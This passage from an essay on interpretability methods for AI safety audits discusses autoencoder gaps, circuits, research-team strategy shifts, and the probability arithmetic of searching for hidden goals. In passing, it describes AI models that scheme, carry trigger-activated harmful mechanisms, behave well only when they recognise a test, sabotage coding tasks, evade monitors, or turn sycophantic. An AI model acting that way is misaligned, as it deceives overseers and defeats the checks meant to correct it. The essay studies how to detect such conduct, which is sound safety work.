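### How much current methods leave out

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of the variance in a model's activations that it reproduces, but even an autoencoder that scores 99.96% can miss a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines models in which a few activation values are vastly larger than the rest. In these models, up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, so an autoencoder can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction and little else.

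Suppose the activations have 10,000 units of variance, with 9,988 along the dominant direction and 12 elsewhere. An autoencoder that reproduces the dominant direction perfectly but misses 4 of the other 12 units explains 99.96% of the total variance, yet it misses a third of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan found a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

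The same problem affects which features look important. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder, on average 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The top features mostly reflected how each training run happened to split the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This correction made the catalogue much more stable, but reduced the error outside the dominant direction by at most about a third.

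Another way to measure the gap is to run the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse its predictions get. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of computing power accurately. The estimate is also two years old, and Delisle and Tan's correction reduced the damage by up to 44% in the models they studied. Newer tools still leave a lot out, though. The NLAs for three Claude models missed 20–40% of the variance.

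All these figures are averages over some collection of text, so they are a poor guide to rare dangers. If a secret phrase activates a harmful mechanism once in a billion tokens, missing that mechanism completely would hardly change the average. Researchers recently found that neurons are easier to interpret than they had thought. In response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was that they can behave unexpectedly in new situations, including ones unlike their training data. Good results on ordinary text may not carry over to those situations.

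A circuit is narrower than a catalogue because it explains one task on one set of inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several hand-made tasks, they removed parts of the model until only those needed for the task remained. The resulting circuits were unusually simple. But to clear a model this way, an auditor would need circuits for everything the model can do and an account of how they interact.

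A mathematician commenting on a later essay by Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, asked whether researchers might explain a model separately on many small sets of inputs without finding one explanation that covers them all. These separate explanations would be enough for an audit if the sets together included every input that mattered. But nobody knows how to list those inputs for a language model, so the auditor would still have to show that none had been missed.

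### Running only the part that researchers understand

A commenter on Nanda's essay proposed a clever way around the problem of the unexplained remainder. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it might contain. They would not have to prove the discarded part harmful or harmless.

One person who replied knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Another objected that an autoencoder's reconstruction could still carry hidden information, because the exact strengths of its features may matter in ways their labels do not describe. Another concern raised in the replies was that many individually understandable parts might do something unexpected in combination.

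If, as Bushnaq estimates, replacing one layer's activations wastes at least nine tenths of the computing power spent on training, a developer would have little reason to release the safer version. The proposal shows what a very accurate account could achieve, but auditors cannot yet use it.

### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without knowing how useful the improvements were. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible.

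The team learned more from testing autoencoders on particular tasks, such as when it compared them with simple probes. It now judges methods by such "proxy tasks", which stand in for a real safety goal. It first tries methods that take little effort, such as reading a model's written reasoning, changing its prompt, or steering it, and aims to find out within about two weeks whether an approach is promising. The team still considers autoencoders useful for exploration and does not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed with more time.

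Nanda and colleagues warn that a good score on a proxy task can be misleading, and they advise researchers to keep looking for differences between the task and the real goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The DeepMind team's new approach suits an auditor who has an incident to explain. The auditor needs only enough evidence about one action to decide whether the model was scheming or confused, and can leave most of the model unexplained. The team says it prefers this kind of work to trying to prove that a model is aligned, so its change of direction is not evidence that partial methods can rule out a danger.

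Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

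The two teams had different reasons. DeepMind's team had been disappointed by its most ambitious tools and found that written reasoning was often informative enough. Anthropic's team worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanda had called readable reasoning very convenient but fragile in his interview with Wiblin.

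If written reasoning continues to become less useful, auditors will depend more on tools that read activations. Improving those tools will then be more urgent, but depending on them more won't make them complete. A monitor for unspoken misalignment can still be valuable if it catches many cases that other safeguards miss, even though a lack of alerts doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### The case for full understanding

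In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the older aim of a complete account of the mechanism. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger shows what the program is doing and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a mechanistic account to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

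His other argument is that a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. This is the best argument for seeking more than partial causal knowledge when an auditor has to predict behaviour in new conditions. An auditor who knows only that a steering direction reduces misconduct in today's tests can't tell whether it will still do so after the next round of training, but might be able to with an account of the steps between the direction and the behaviour.

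Gao also argues that ambitious research does have clear measures of progress. Researchers can score descriptions of features by simulation and circuits by causal scrubbing. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks the field should reward results that pass harder tests, even when they look no more impressive than earlier work.

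Researchers have made progress by the weaker measures. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* adds that larger and sparser models were both more capable and easier to explain. However, the team trained these models from scratch to be easy to interpret, and Gao does not expect the method to scale to frontier models. He hopes that a fully understood model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to interpret the next one.

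One commenter on the essay doubted that the goal was attainable. A language model contains far more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Components that take over for each other, as in the GPT-2 circuit, also make this hard to show in practice. The commenter added that if Gao would accept a strong but incomplete argument, his aim is not very different from the pragmatic one.

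That objection seems right about certainty, but Gao could fairly reply that an account with gaps can still be much better than a steering experiment at predicting what a model will do after a change. Another commenter suggested that a deeper account might also reduce selection for models that evade a monitor. If developers repeatedly select models that look good to a partial monitor, they may end up with models that hide what it detects. A deeper account might help them correct the cause of the problem instead.

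Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the assumption, roughly, that researchers can explain a very complex system by working up from its smallest parts. If they are right, no auditor should expect to clear a model by mapping all of its circuits. Their argument is much weaker against probes, steering and controlled changes to a prompt, because none of these requires explaining the smallest parts.

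In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, answers several such doubts. He points out that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, so there is reason to keep trying with neural networks. Still, a system can be fully visible and too complicated for a person to understand.

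Potts concedes more on safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no convincing safety success to cite. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published in September 2025, is a better example of a safety success, but it relied on steering and did not involve a complete account of the mechanism.

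### Do test-task scores crowd out understanding?

If most researchers choose projects that will produce useful results soon, nobody may develop the methods needed to rule out a danger. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this worry in a comment on the DeepMind team's post. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. He later clarified that DeepMind's approach was not his main target and that he considers it more principled than much other safety research.

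Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should pursue curiosity-driven research but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Ngo's objection matters for how a field divides its effort over a decade, but it gives little guidance to an auditor who has to report on a model before its release.

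*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) distinguishes learning something true about a model from improving a chosen measure. The essay complains that researchers who work with activations have extra overhead, yet compete on the measure against people who only use prompts. The methods that survive are those that do best on the measure, whether or not they teach anyone how the model works. The essay's example is the NLA, whose creators acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain.

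This is a fair criticism of an NLA as an explanation, and the CHIVE results support it, but it matters less when an auditor is only looking for something to investigate. The two scoreboards also overlap more than the essay suggests. CHIVE's test-task score measures whether an explanation supports correct predictions about interventions, which is what Woodward's account of causes requires. Nanda and colleagues make the same point about auditing games, where the task is to find out what is going on inside a model. Bad test tasks can draw effort away from understanding, but a task that requires predictions about new interventions can measure it, though not whether an explanation includes every step of the mechanism.

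### What a partial account can support

Finding nothing can be reassuring without a complete account, as long as the search would probably have found a problem if there was one. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden goal before the search, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises false alarms, then

P(hidden goal, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

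Suppose p is 10%. If a search that finds nine out of ten such goals found nothing, the probability would fall to about 1.1%. With a search that finds half, it would fall to 5.3%. To reach 0.1%, the search would have to find about 99.1% of them. A search based on a complete understanding of the model would have d = 1, but so would any other search that never missed such a goal.

Nobody knows d for a real model. In AuditBench, the best tool found the planted behaviour in about 87% of runs on models trained on documents, but in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. With the same 10% starting probability, those rates would leave a probability of about 1.4% and 7%, respectively. Nobody knows which group, if either, a model with a naturally developed goal would resemble.

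Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two searches that each find 70% of hidden goals would together miss 9% if their failures were independent. If neither found anything, the probability of a hidden goal would then be about 1%. If both searches missed the same goals, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at about 3%. This is why Nanda recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Reading activations may catch something that behavioural tests miss, even if it is no more reliable than they are. But a capable model that was trying to hide could defeat both kinds of test.

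Partial causal knowledge can also address a weakness in behavioural evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a coding agent will sabotage fewer than one task in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the agent would complete 3,000 test tasks without sabotage only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding no sabotage in 3,000 tasks would be decent evidence for the claim. But the agent might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. If it still commits no sabotage when researchers use steering to suppress that recognition, this explanation becomes less likely. The researchers would need to confirm that the steering worked and left the agent able to carry out sabotage, but they would not need to trace every step of its reasoning.

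The claim would still apply only to tasks like those in the test, and it would not cover behavior set off by a trigger that appears once in a billion prompts. To guard against such a trigger, the developer could limit what the agent can do, for example by denying it access to important systems. The safety claim would then depend less on the model's goals, and an undiscovered goal would do less damage.

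Some claims require a fuller account of the mechanism. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had apparently drowned out the old fact without deleting it. The experiment was good evidence that the edit changed the model's answers, but a developer who claims to have deleted dangerous knowledge has to show that the knowledge is gone.

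People outside a company also need to be able to check its safety claims. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. Reviewers with this access can judge whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents. They would need to run their own tests on the model to look for dangers the company missed.
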